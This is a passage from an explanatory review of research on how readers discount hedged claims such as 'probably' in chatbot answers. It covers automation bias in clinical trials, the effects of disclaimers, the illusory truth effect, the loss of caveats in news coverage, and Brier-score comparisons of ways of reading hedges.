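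The experiment that would test whether readers overlook "probably" could also test whether doubt spreads to unhedged sentences. Readers of both the hedged and unhedged versions would also need to rate the plain claim about frozen rice.

It would need many more readers than most studies of AI answers have had. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, each version needs about 390 readers for an 80% chance of detecting a spillover of five points:

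*2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 / 5)² ≈ 392*

Villavicencio and colleagues had 48 people per group. Researchers could use fewer readers if each one rated all eight plain sentences, but answering many questions about accuracy might make readers more suspicious than they were while reading. Researchers would do better to ask about the frozen rice first, before any question draws attention to the hedged claims.

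## Whether readers act on a doubt they have noticed

A reader of the rice answer can know which sentence is doubtful and still eat the rice on day four. To act on the doubt, she has to notice the word "probably", believe the claim less, decide whether to check it, and change her plans if the claim looks wrong. Experiments usually record only the final decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists 18 studies of people using AI. All 18 looked at reliance, but only six looked at checking and two at scepticism. Participants in the other studies who followed a wrong answer may have missed the signs of trouble, or noticed them and carried on.

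### Automation bias and complacency

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in doctors who used computerised decision aids. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and relates automation bias to complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little. Complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention.

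Automation bias leads to two kinds of error: acting on wrong advice (commission) and failing to act because the system raised no alarm (omission). If rice really keeps for only two days, a reader who eats it on day four because of the chatbot's answer makes an error of commission. If the claim about frozen rice is also wrong, and she doesn't check it because it has no hedge, her error is closer to one of omission.

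Workload mainly affects whether readers notice a hedge. Someone who reads the answer while cooking may never register "probably", and a more visible hedge might help her. The effort of checking mainly affects what readers choose to do once they have noticed. Someone who sees the hedge but doesn't want to search food-safety sites has decided not to check, and a more visible hedge won't reduce the effort. A system's record affects both attention and choice, because after a run of right answers people watch less closely and also have less reason to check. Attention and choice aren't fully separate, though. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention plays a part in automation bias too, since people can look at contrary evidence without taking it in.

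The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Links to sources make checking easier and are among the more reliable ways to reduce reliance on wrong answers. Signs of doubt don't make checking easier, and uncertainty scores on reasoning steps even led people to click fewer links.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much harm an AI with a good record can do. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

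| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Implied score on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the two middle columns, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. A radiologist who accepted all 40 would have scored 70%, higher than either of the two less experienced groups. Those groups accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected some right ones. These figures don't include ratings made without AI, so part of the gap between the two middle columns may be there because right suggestions helped, rather than because wrong ones did harm.

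### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had reason to be wary, since all had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, they worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions. For the other, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

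According to the newsletter writer Patel, the doctors who got the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, and the others averaged 84.9%. The difference is 11.6 points, but he gives the loss as 14, presumably after a statistical adjustment.

Even the larger figure understates the effect of a wrong suggestion on someone who reads it. If the errors did all their damage in the three flawed cases, the loss in those cases was about 23 points. If the 30% or so who didn't consult ChatGPT lost nothing, the loss among the rest was about

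*11.6 × (6 / 3) / 0.7 ≈ 33 points*

But the comparison group had good advice from ChatGPT, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. No group worked alone, so we can't tell how the doctors with flawed suggestions would have done unaided.

Other studies do suggest that wrong advice leaves people worse off than no advice. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026) reports on a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations significantly lowered junior medical students' accuracy, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over no explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations also made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. Correct recommendations raised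 the chance of a right decision by a factor of ten.

Experience seems to protect people from misleading AI answers, but experienced people also have less to gain from AI help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. The benefit was markedly smaller when the lists were biased.

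Lay people can also fail to use good advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources. A chatbot that makes such readers more doubtful could therefore do harm as well as good.

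None of these trials compared hedged with unhedged advice. The radiologists saw only a suggested category, and NEJM Clinician describes chatbots' errors as "plausible-sounding". The reviewers in *Augmentation or erosion?* think that fluent, assured language could well make automation bias more likely, but they found no study that tested this directly. The trials therefore show how much wrong advice can mislead even trained people, but not whether a hedge such as "probably" would have prevented this.

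### Deciding from the opening words

In the first experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people each saw 106 questions about obscure capital cities. With each question, they saw only the beginning of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", without the city. They then chose either to rely on Marvin or to look up the answer later.

Participants relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones such as "The answer is" about as often. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A chatbot can therefore sound certain just by leaving out hedges. This is a problem if a model doesn't hedge its errors, and the 2023 models in the study rarely hedged unless the researchers asked them to.

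Participants evidently can act on a doubt they have noticed. But looking up the answer cost them nothing, because they only had to press a button saying that they would do it. In later experiments, a right answer from Marvin earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. If Marvin's answer has a probability *p* of being right, relying on it earns on average

*p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1*

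On average, a player gains by looking up an answer only when she thinks it more likely wrong than right (*p* above one half). Someone with real leftovers would have to spend time looking it up, so she might go ahead without checking at the same level of doubt.

The later experiments also showed players Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and told them how each decision turned out. When confident answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong, players learned the pattern. They relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the hedged ones in the early rounds, and on 99% and about 1% after 20 rounds.

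In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers in confident wording during the first 20 rounds, and players relied on them 73% of the time. Marvin's wording was accurate for the remaining 30 rounds, but players made the right decision in only 86% of them. Needlessly hedging five right answers had a much smaller lasting effect, with players making the right decision 98% of the time once the wording was accurate again. Each version had only about 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth. Since nobody could score well without using the wording, this probably removed some of the people who ignored it.

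Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I.*, used the same kind of game to test whether a phrase has the same effect in different settings. They recruited 50 people for each of three experiments and again hid the answers. In one experiment, each participant played with two AI agents that used the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's". One agent mixed these with very confident phrases, and the other mixed them with hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases significantly less when they came from the more confident agent.

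If "probably" works the same way in long answers, it should weaken a claim more in an answer with nine firm sentences than in one with six other hedges. But participants in the game saw the phrases one at a time, where they couldn't overlook them.

People also relied about 10% more on the AI for questions that involved calculation, though its wording was no more confident. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by only 1.7 percentage points on average. *REL-A.I.* also reports a 30% difference in reliance between people who saw the greeting agent as more competent and people who saw it as less competent. That difference is a correlation, so the 1.7 points are a better estimate of the effect of adding a greeting.

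### Hedges in other languages

A hedge may also have less effect in a language whose speakers hedge a lot. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. Participants spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Each person saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening of the AI's reply and chose whether to rely on it.

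They also asked language models thousands of exam questions and told them to include an expression of certainty or uncertainty. Some of the confident answers were wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives what Rathi and colleagues call the overreliance risk:

*overreliance risk = share of confident replies people rely on × share of confident replies that are wrong*

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
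|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident replies | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's confident replies were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

The risk was highest in Japanese for both models. With GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, it was nearly 1.6 times the English figure. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller Meta model, more than half of the confident Japanese replies would have been both wrong and relied on.

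These are estimates, because nobody in the study relied on an actual wrong answer. The multiplication assumes that people can't tell wrong answers from right ones, but someone who reads "the capital of France is Lyon" may well reject it. The reliance rates and the error rates also come from different questions. The models date from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

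The finding about hedges doesn't depend on those error rates. The same bilingual people relied more on replies with any expression of certainty or uncertainty, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese replies, in keeping with Japanese custom, compared with about 4% of its English ones. A Japanese speaker who often hears "I think" from people who are sure has good reason to read less doubt into it. English speakers might come to do the same if chatbots hedged most of their sentences, though the Japanese result reflects a lifetime of conversation rather than a few months of using a chatbot.

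### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

A disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" gives readers less to act on than a hedge does, because the same line appears under every answer. Readers who already know that chatbots make mistakes learn nothing from it and can sensibly ignore it.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak and colleagues asked 186 fourth-year medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then got feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, arguing for the diagnosis they had rejected. Half of them also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, the warning made no significant difference to how often students followed the feedback.

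The cases were designed to show signs of both diagnoses, so a student who changed her mind wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The warning didn't make students more resistant to a persuasive argument, but the trial didn't test whether it would have helped them catch a plain error.

Bo and colleagues' reminder to verify did help people with logic questions, but not with the jars. It was worded as an instruction and appeared as the last sentence of the advice, in the chatbot's voice, which perhaps made it harder to ignore than a line at the bottom of the screen.

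More detailed warnings can lower people's trust in AI. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a set of cards that explained particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. The 500 participants then looked at the same five health conversations. Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the one-line disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards (*d* = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

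The cards did not make people significantly more or less confident about when to rely on AI (3.85 with the cards, 3.97 with the disclaimer). Compared with the disclaimer group, people who knew more about AI felt more confident after the cards, while those who knew less mainly lost trust. The researchers measured attitudes, not decisions. Everyone saw at least a disclaimer, so the experiment can't show what effect the disclaimer had.

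*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a similar split in work by Spearing and colleagues, whose warnings about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A note that the chatbot is often wrong about storage times would direct a reader to the four-day claim.

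Hedges also direct the reader there, and in at least one large experiment, "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to follow medical answers. But no trial seems to have put a worded hedge and a disclaimer on the same answers. The chat records that Biswas and Lin analysed don't settle how the two compare, because the disclaimers appeared in only some answers and so were more informative than a permanent line under the chat.

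Nobody seems to have properly tested whether disclaimers lose their effect with repetition. Bo and colleagues expect them to, because people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, but each of their participants saw only four pieces of advice. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) reports signs of such fatigue from a survey of 52 people who rated short passages of advice. On passages about AI, they gave a banner at the top 3.11 out of 5 for its influence on their opinion.

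That evidence is very weak. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence 3.12 on average, so the question did not measure the disclaimer's influence. The survey also didn't vary how often people had seen a warning. A proper test would show the same people the same disclaimer for several weeks, include some wrong answers, and compare how many of those they followed in the first and last weeks.

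Repetition may be less of a problem for warnings in medical answers, because they have become rare. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study of AI models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen others. About 1% of the 2025 outputs included a warning that the AI isn't qualified to give medical guidance. The study didn't count advice to see a doctor as such a warning.

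### When following a hedged answer makes sense

A reader who follows a hedged answer isn't necessarily biased. Suppose she has to answer a yes-or-no question at once and knows nothing about the subject. A hedged answer that is right 60% of the time beats a coin toss, so she should follow it every time. She would then agree with the AI 100% of the time, as she would with unhedged answers, even if she had taken the hedge fully into account.

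This affects how to interpret some results on overreliance. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right on their own and 46.1% right after reading the AI's advice, which was correct about half the time. They would have scored about 50% if they had accepted all of the advice. Each wrong answer they adopted counts as overreliance, even though accepting every answer would have raised their score.

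Whether to check depends on the stakes as well as the doubt. If a claim has a probability *p* of being true and acting on a false one costs *L*, then a check that costs *c* and always finds the truth is worthwhile only when

*c < (1 − p) × L*

Suppose food poisoning would be 100 units of trouble for the reader and a search would be 30. If she thinks the four-day claim is 80% likely to be true, her expected loss from trusting it is 20, so she doesn't search. If "probably" lowers her belief to 65%, the expected loss is 35, so she searches. If a search were 40 units of trouble, she would skip it in both cases, even though the hedge lowered her belief by the same 15 points. If she were feeding a baby, the loss from food poisoning would be much larger, and she might check even the unhedged claim.

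An experimenter can separate this kind of reasoning from automation bias by changing something that should affect a sensible reader's decision. For example, she could tell one group that the AI's hedged answers to yes-or-no questions are right 60% of the time, and another group that theirs are right 40% of the time. People who know nothing else about the questions should follow the hedged answers in the first group and choose the opposite in the second, while people with a strong automation bias would follow them in both.

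A researcher could also offer to sell participants the correct answer. If each right answer pays a dollar and the hedged answers are right 60% of the time, following one earns 60 cents on average. Knowing the correct answer would add 40 cents, so it is worth buying for 10 cents but not for 50. Participants who won't pay 10 cents either haven't taken in the doubt or are choosing badly. Asking them afterwards whether the answer contained a hedge, and how likely they thought it was to be true, would help to show which.

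Some people may follow any adviser, human or machine. A study could measure how much of the effect comes from automation by giving another group the same hedged answers, attributed to a human expert with the same track record.

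## Whether the discount lasts

Most experiments with hedged AI answers asked for a judgment within minutes, but readers may use an answer days later. Someone who cooks rice on Monday and asks a chatbot how long it keeps may not decide whether to eat it until Friday, when she has probably closed the chat and is relying on memory. If she remembers "four days" but forgets "probably", the hedge won't help her decide, even if it lowered her belief when she read it.

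### Statements once called improbable

In *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely*, Stanley, Yang and Marsh (2019) tested whether words such as "likely" and "improbable" still affect belief after a delay. In four studies, participants read statements with such qualifiers, and two days later rated how true those statements and some new ones were. The first study used qualifiers with opposite meanings, such as "certain" and "impossible", while the other three used only qualifiers that cast doubt on the statement.

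Participants rated the old statements as more likely to be true than the new ones, even when every qualifier had cast doubt. Calling a statement improbable or impossible therefore left it more believable two days later than never mentioning it. Three further studies suggested that the effect did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifiers. A reader might therefore remember that the chatbot was unsure about the rice and still find the claim convincing.

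But this comparison doesn't show how much of a local discount survives. Suppose people who have never seen the four-day claim rate it at 50 out of 100, and people who read it two days ago without a hedge rate it at 62. If those who read it with "probably" rate it at 56, they believe it more than a new claim, but a six-point discount remains. If they rate it at 62, the discount is gone. Both results would count as "truer than new". The paper's title makes the stronger claim that qualifying language "does not influence later truth judgments". The first study bears most directly on that claim because it included qualifiers from both ends of the scale.

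The words also differ from most of a chatbot's hedges. A reader who trusts the source should believe a statement marked "impossible" less than one she has never seen, so rating it higher is a mistake. But "probably" means that a claim is more likely true than false, so she should believe it more than a new claim that could go either way. If she still rates it higher two days later, she may simply have learned something.

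### Why a familiar sentence feels true

Stanley and colleagues attribute their result to fluency, which is how easy something is to read or think about. The reader first sees the claim about refrigerated rice on Monday. When she sees it again on a website on Wednesday, she reads it more easily and takes the ease as a sign that it is true. The earlier "probably" doesn't make the claim harder to read the second time, so the feeling of truth can outweigh the hedge.

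The illusory truth effect is the general tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. Using ease of processing as a clue to truth makes some sense. Brashier and Marsh point out in *Judging Truth* that most claims people meet are true, so having seen a claim before is usually some reason, though a weak one, to believe it. But a statement can also be easy to process for reasons unrelated to its truth. For example, people rate statements as truer when the font is easier to read.

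*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 results from 31,184 participants. After a correction for small studies that report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by *g* = 0.37 (*g* is similar to *d*). At that size, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time. In studies with a delay of more than a week, the average effect was still 0.25.

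One earlier reading is enough to make a statement seem truer. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes two experiments in which people read trivia statements, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, up to 27 times and rated how true they were a week later. Ratings rose with the number of repetitions, but the largest increase came the second time people saw a statement.

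### Evidence that qualifiers keep working

The main challenge to Stanley and colleagues comes from the same meta-analysis, in which Ye and colleagues sorted results by whether people had received a cue, at the first reading, that a statement was true or false. The cues included qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that", fact-checkers' labels, unreliable sources and corrections. Without a cue, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.43. With a cue that the statement was false, people rated repeated statements slightly lower than new ones (*g* = −0.18).

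For doubtful qualifiers alone, the paper gives −0.57, based on only seven results. It prints the figure like an average effect, but it is probably a reduction compared with no cue. The figures for the five types of false cue average about −0.68 when weighted by the number of results. That is close to the −0.66 the paper gives for the overall reduction, and far from the average effect of −0.18. If so, doubtful qualifiers bring the effect down to roughly

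*0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14*

People would then believe a statement they had seen described as unlikely about as much as a new statement, and clearly less than a repeated statement with no qualifier. The difference between the two repeated statements would be the discount that lasted until the test.

The two findings are compatible if qualifiers work for about a day and then fade. About three quarters of the results in the meta-analysis came from tests within a day of the first reading, while Stanley and colleagues tested readers after two days. Ye and colleagues had too little data to test whether the effect of a cue depends on the delay.

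Judging whether a statement is true while first reading it gives a similar kind of protection, but this disappears after about two days. When people make that judgment, repetition later raises their truth ratings by only 0.10, compared with 0.42 after an unrelated task and 0.47 after just reading or listening. If a hedge works by making the reader stop and ask whether the claim is right, its effect might fade at the same rate.

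### Whether familiarity becomes belief

People may rate a statement as truer because it feels true, without changing what they believe. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, describe how this could happen. A person reads a false statement but doesn't draw conclusions from it or use it to make plans. It feels true only when a researcher shows it to her again and asks her to rate it. On this account, a hedged claim read earlier wouldn't affect a reader's later decision unless she saw the claim again.

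Mikell and Powell tested the account with statements that followed from, or contradicted, what people had read earlier. One false premise, that the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903, implies that it was held during both world wars. Another, that no American astronauts had died since the *Challenger* explosion in 1986, contradicts the true statement that the shuttle *Columbia* disintegrated over Texas in 2003, but only if the reader infers that its crew died. Familiarity might make the *Columbia* statement seem truer, but it shouldn't make it seem less true. If people who had read the false premise rated the *Columbia* statement as less true, they must have drawn a conclusion from the premise.

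In three experiments in *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025), participants knew that some of the premises were false, but reading a premise still moved their ratings of related statements up or down, in the direction it implied. If half of people would otherwise call an implied statement true, reading the premise would raise that share to about 57% in the first two experiments and 53% in the third, based on the estimates for true-or-false answers.

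In the third and most careful experiment, every judgment came with a reminder that the statements could be false, and the researchers excluded participants who failed attention or comprehension checks. Its result is also the least certain. The main estimate was only just distinguishable from zero (0.14, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.27), and the estimate for true-or-false answers could not be distinguished from zero. In the first experiment, premises from a true-or-false quiz had about a third of the effect of premises presented as facts. People therefore seem to believe a little of what they read even when they know it may be false.

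If hedged claims work the same way, the reader might use the four-day claim on Friday without seeing it again, or decide that Monday's risotto is safe too. But participants rated everything in a single session, so the experiments don't show whether such beliefs last for days. The warnings also applied to all the statements equally, as a disclaimer does.

After a longer delay, people can forget whether a statement affirmed or denied something. Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2015) had people rate how interesting some statements were, then judge the truth of statements that contradicted them. When tested straight away, people rated the contradictions as less true than new statements, but after a week they rated them as *more* true. They seem to have remembered that the topic was familiar but forgotten what they had read about it. If people can confuse a claim with its opposite after a week,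 they could easily confuse "will keep" with "will probably keep".

### Corrections and distrusted sources

False information can keep influencing people's reasoning even when they remember the correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, found that the effect depends on the form of the information. They asked 1,500 people to guess what percentage of analysts' evaluations of an imaginary company were positive. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a short story that supported it. They then learned whether the verdict was about a different company and therefore worthless.

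Worthless verdicts should not have moved the final guesses, but they moved them by about 1 percentage point without a story and by 4.2 points with one. The extra effect remained when participants knew from the start that the information was irrelevant, but it disappeared when the story was neutral in tone. About a third of the extra effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them.

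Participants gave their answers almost immediately, so forgetting can't explain the result. A hedged claim, unlike a retracted one, still deserves some belief, but the result suggests that readers will find some hedged claims harder to discount than others. A reader can fairly easily discount a bare claim such as "probably four days". But if a chatbot tells a vivid story about a family who fell ill after eating rice and adds that the cause is uncertain, the story may affect the reader more than the caveat.

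The sleeper effect takes longer. People who distrust the source of a message discount it at first, but the message persuades them more over time because they stop connecting it with the source. In a 1951 experiment, Hovland and Weiss gave people the same articles attributed to either trusted or distrusted sources. The trusted sources persuaded more people at first, but the difference had mostly disappeared four weeks later. Unlike the illusory truth effect, the sleeper effect doesn't require people to see the message again.

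A meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that the sleeper effect is stronger when the message and the reason to doubt it both make a strong initial impression, and when the doubt comes after the message. "Probably" makes a weak impression and comes before "four days", so it meets neither condition for doubt. A convincing paragraph followed by "but I'm not sure about any of this" fits the conditions better. A caveat at the end may therefore be easy to notice but easy to separate from the claim later.

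### Remembering and retelling

The reader may also tell someone else what she learned. Liu and Fox Tree reported in 2012 that hedges help people remember information but make them less likely to retell it. If the same is true of AI answers, "probably" would help her remember the four-day claim but make her less likely to mention it to her flatmate. Hedging would then limit the spread of doubtful claims. But if she tells her flatmate only that "rice keeps for four days", the flatmate won't know the claim was hedged and can't discount it for that reason.

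The benefit for memory may not extend to other signs of doubt. In *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences*, Fazio and Watson studied breaks in the flow of speech, such as "um". These breaks affected whether listeners believed a sentence but did not always help them remember it. A second experiment suggested that listeners were reasoning about the speaker, not just reacting to a sentence that was harder to process. If readers treat "probably" the same way, they first discount a sentence because of what they infer about the chatbot. For the discount to last, they would have to remember that inference or make it again.

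### From press release to news story

Journalism provides the best records of what happens to caveats when people pass information on, because researchers can compare a news story with the press release behind it. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 996 university and journal press releases and 1,250 news stories. Only about one release in seven had a caveat on its health advice or causal claims.

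When a release had a caveat on its advice, 47% of the resulting stories had one too. When it didn't, 8.5% of stories had one. The odds ratio compares the odds of a caveat in the two cases:

*(0.47 / 0.53) / (0.085 / 0.915) ≈ 9.5*

For claims about causes, the shares were 46% and 10%, which give an odds ratio of about 7.7. The paper's summary gives this ratio as 9.5 as well, but its main text gives 7.6, which fits the percentages better. More than half of the stories based on releases with caveats had none, so caveats survived less often than odds ratios of this size suggest.

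These are correlations, and press officers who write caveats may also attract more careful journalists. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 press releases, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). For about half of the releases, chosen at random, they suggested adding a statement about cause and effect if there wasn't one already. An example was that an observational study could not show that drinking wine had caused a higher risk of cancer. Press officers could refuse the suggestion.

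Such statements appeared in 15% of news stories from the releases chosen for this treatment and 10% of stories from the others, which was not a significant difference. But the treatment changed the releases less than planned. About 40% of the releases chosen for it ended up with a statement. So did 17% of the others, because many press officers added one unprompted. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by what they actually contained, 20% of stories had a statement if the release had one, and under 1% did if the release had none.

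That second comparison is no longer randomised, but the two results agree better than they seem to. If a statement in the release raises the share of stories with one by about 20 percentage points, the trial should have found a gap of about

*(0.40 − 0.17) × 20 ≈ 4.6 points*

The actual gap was 5 points, which is consistent with press releases causing the caveats in the news, but the trial was too imprecise to establish this.

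Adams and colleagues also tracked cautious wording inside the claims themselves, such as "may increase" or "is linked to". The table shows how often such wording appeared in news stories, depending on whether the press release used it. The last two rows cover only observational studies.

| Form of caution | Year of study | Release had it | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat on health advice | 2016 | 47% | 8.5% |
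| Caveat on a claim about causes | 2016 | 46% | 10% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 2019 | 20% | under 1% |
| Cautious wording in the main claim | 2019 | 64% | 34% |
| Cautious wording in the headline | 2019 | 56% | 23% |

In the 2019 study, cautious wording within a claim reached the news far more often than a separate statement about cause and effect. Part of the difference arises because journalists often used cautious words anyway. Even so, the gap between the two columns is 30 points for main claims and about 19 for separate statements. A journalist can cut a separate sentence without rewording the claim, but has to rewrite the claim to remove "may". Experiments with short news stories found that separate caveats strongly affect readers at the time, so the most noticeable form of caution may be the easiest to lose.

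More caveats would be lost each time a claim was passed on. If each retelling kept a caveat 46% of the time, about 21% of claims would still have theirs after two retellings. At 20% each time, only 4% would. Ordinary readers may keep fewer caveats than journalists do, because a journalist can look back at the press release while a reader has only her memory of the answer. But someone who copies a chatbot's answer into a message passes on every hedge in it.

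### Learning what a chatbot means by "probably"

A reader who uses the same chatbot every day may also come to understand its hedges differently. Schuster and Degen studied how listeners learn what a particular speaker means by words such as "might" and "probably" in *I know what you're probably going to say*. They illustrate this with three imaginary speakers who can say only "might", "probably" or "almost certainly".

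The first speaker uses "probably" for chances above 60% and "almost certainly" for chances above 90%. If she says it will probably snow, a listener who knows her habits infers a chance of 60% to 90%, since she would have used the stronger phrase for anything higher. The second speaker sets the limits at 75% and 95%, so his "probably" means 75% to 95%. The third speaker has the same limits as the second but dislikes saying "almost certainly". She would say "probably" even when she was nearly sure, so her "probably" could mean 75% to 100%.

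In the first experiment, 420 participants saw a man tell a girl about her chances of getting a blue or orange gumball from a machine that they could see but she couldn't. They rated how likely he was to choose each of two phrases, and participants differed in what they expected him to say. They also expected "You might get a blue one" across a wider range of chances when the other option was "You'll get a blue one" than when it was "You'll probably get a blue one".

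Later experiments introduced speakers who were more cautious or more confident than usual. After brief exposure, listeners changed both what they expected a speaker to say and how they interpreted the speaker's words. In the model that best fitted their answers, listeners learned the range of probabilities each word covers and which words the speaker prefers.

If a chatbot says "probably" about claims that are almost always right, its regular users will probably discount those claims less over time, and they would be right to. If its hedged claims often turn out to be wrong, users will probably discount them more. In a trivia game with feedback after every round, people learned to avoid an AI's hedged answers when those answers were always wrong.

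Learning would be much slower without that feedback. Gumballs show the odds directly, whereas a reader who eats four-day-old rice and feels fine has learned very little, because she might have been fine even if the claim was wrong. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 70% or 90% of the chatbot's "probably" claims are true. She checks ten of them and finds that nine are right. The odds in favour of 90% are then

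*(0.9 / 0.7)⁹ × (0.1 / 0.3) ≈ 3.2*

That is about three to one, after more checking than most people would do. Meanwhile, she may judge by how confident the chatbot sounds in general, or by what her friends mean by "probably".

If readers discount hedged claims less after months of use, they may have learned that the chatbot is usually right when it hedges, or they may have stopped noticing the hedges. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by making the hedged claims less reliable and letting readers see the errors. Readers who had learned how reliable hedged claims were should start to discount them again, while readers who no longer noticed the hedges would have no reason to treat hedged and plain claims differently.

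## Whether discounting makes readers more accurate

Discounting hedged claims makes readers more accurate only if those claims are wrong more often than plain ones and readers discount them by roughly the right amount. If a chatbot puts "probably" in a sentence that is as reliable as the rest, a reader who ignores the word ends up with more accurate beliefs than one who takes it seriously. Evidence that readers discount hedged claims therefore doesn't show that doing so makes them more accurate.

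### Scoring a reader's beliefs

The Brier score measures how accurate a person's beliefs are. Each claim's score is the squared difference between the probability she gives it and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the average over all the claims, and lower is better. A claim she believes at 90% scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. Believing every claim at 50% always gives a score of 0.25.

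Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims. It states 70 plainly, and 90% of those are true. It hedges the other 30, and 60% of those are true. A reader whose beliefs match these rates scores

*0.7 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81) + 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) = 0.135*

Overall, 81 of the 100 claims are true. A reader who ignores the hedges but has a good idea of the chatbot's overall accuracy would give every claim an 81% chance of being true. The table compares these two readers with a third, who lets the hedges lower her belief in every claim to 60%. The last column shows their scores if the hedges carry no information, so that hedged and plain claims are both true 81% of the time.

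| Reader | Belief in plain claims | Belief in hedged claims | Score if hedges are informative | Score if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts only the hedged claims | 90% | 60% | 0.135 | 0.173 |
| Ignores the hedges | 81% | 81% | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Doubts everything | 60% | 60% | 0.198 | 0.198 |

Discounting hedged sentences scores 0.019 better than ignoring the hedges when the hedges are informative, and 0.019 worse when they are not. Doubting everything is the worst policy in both cases, because most of the claims are true. Readers lose accuracy in the same way when they reject correct answers along with wrong ones, as people may have done with coloured words in the experiment by Bo and colleagues.

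The size of the discount matters less than one might expect. If a share *q* of some group of claims is true and a reader believes each of them with probability *p*, her average score on the group is

*q(1 − q) + (p − q)²*

The first term is the same for everyone, and the second is the penalty for being off. The penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a reader can't improve her expected score by reporting something other than what she believes. Because the error is squared, small errors add very little to the penalty. A reader who gives the plain claims a 90% chance of being true does better than one who ignores the hedges if she puts the hedged claims between about 35% and 85%. That range includes the averages people gave for "probable" (71%) and "may happen" (42%) in Kucharski's quiz.

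Small amounts of spillover reduce her accuracy only slightly, for the same reason. If the hedges also lower her belief in the plain claims by 5 points, she loses about a tenth of the accuracy she gained from discounting. She would do better to ignore the hedges only if spillover exceeded about 16 points.

### What people believed about AI answers

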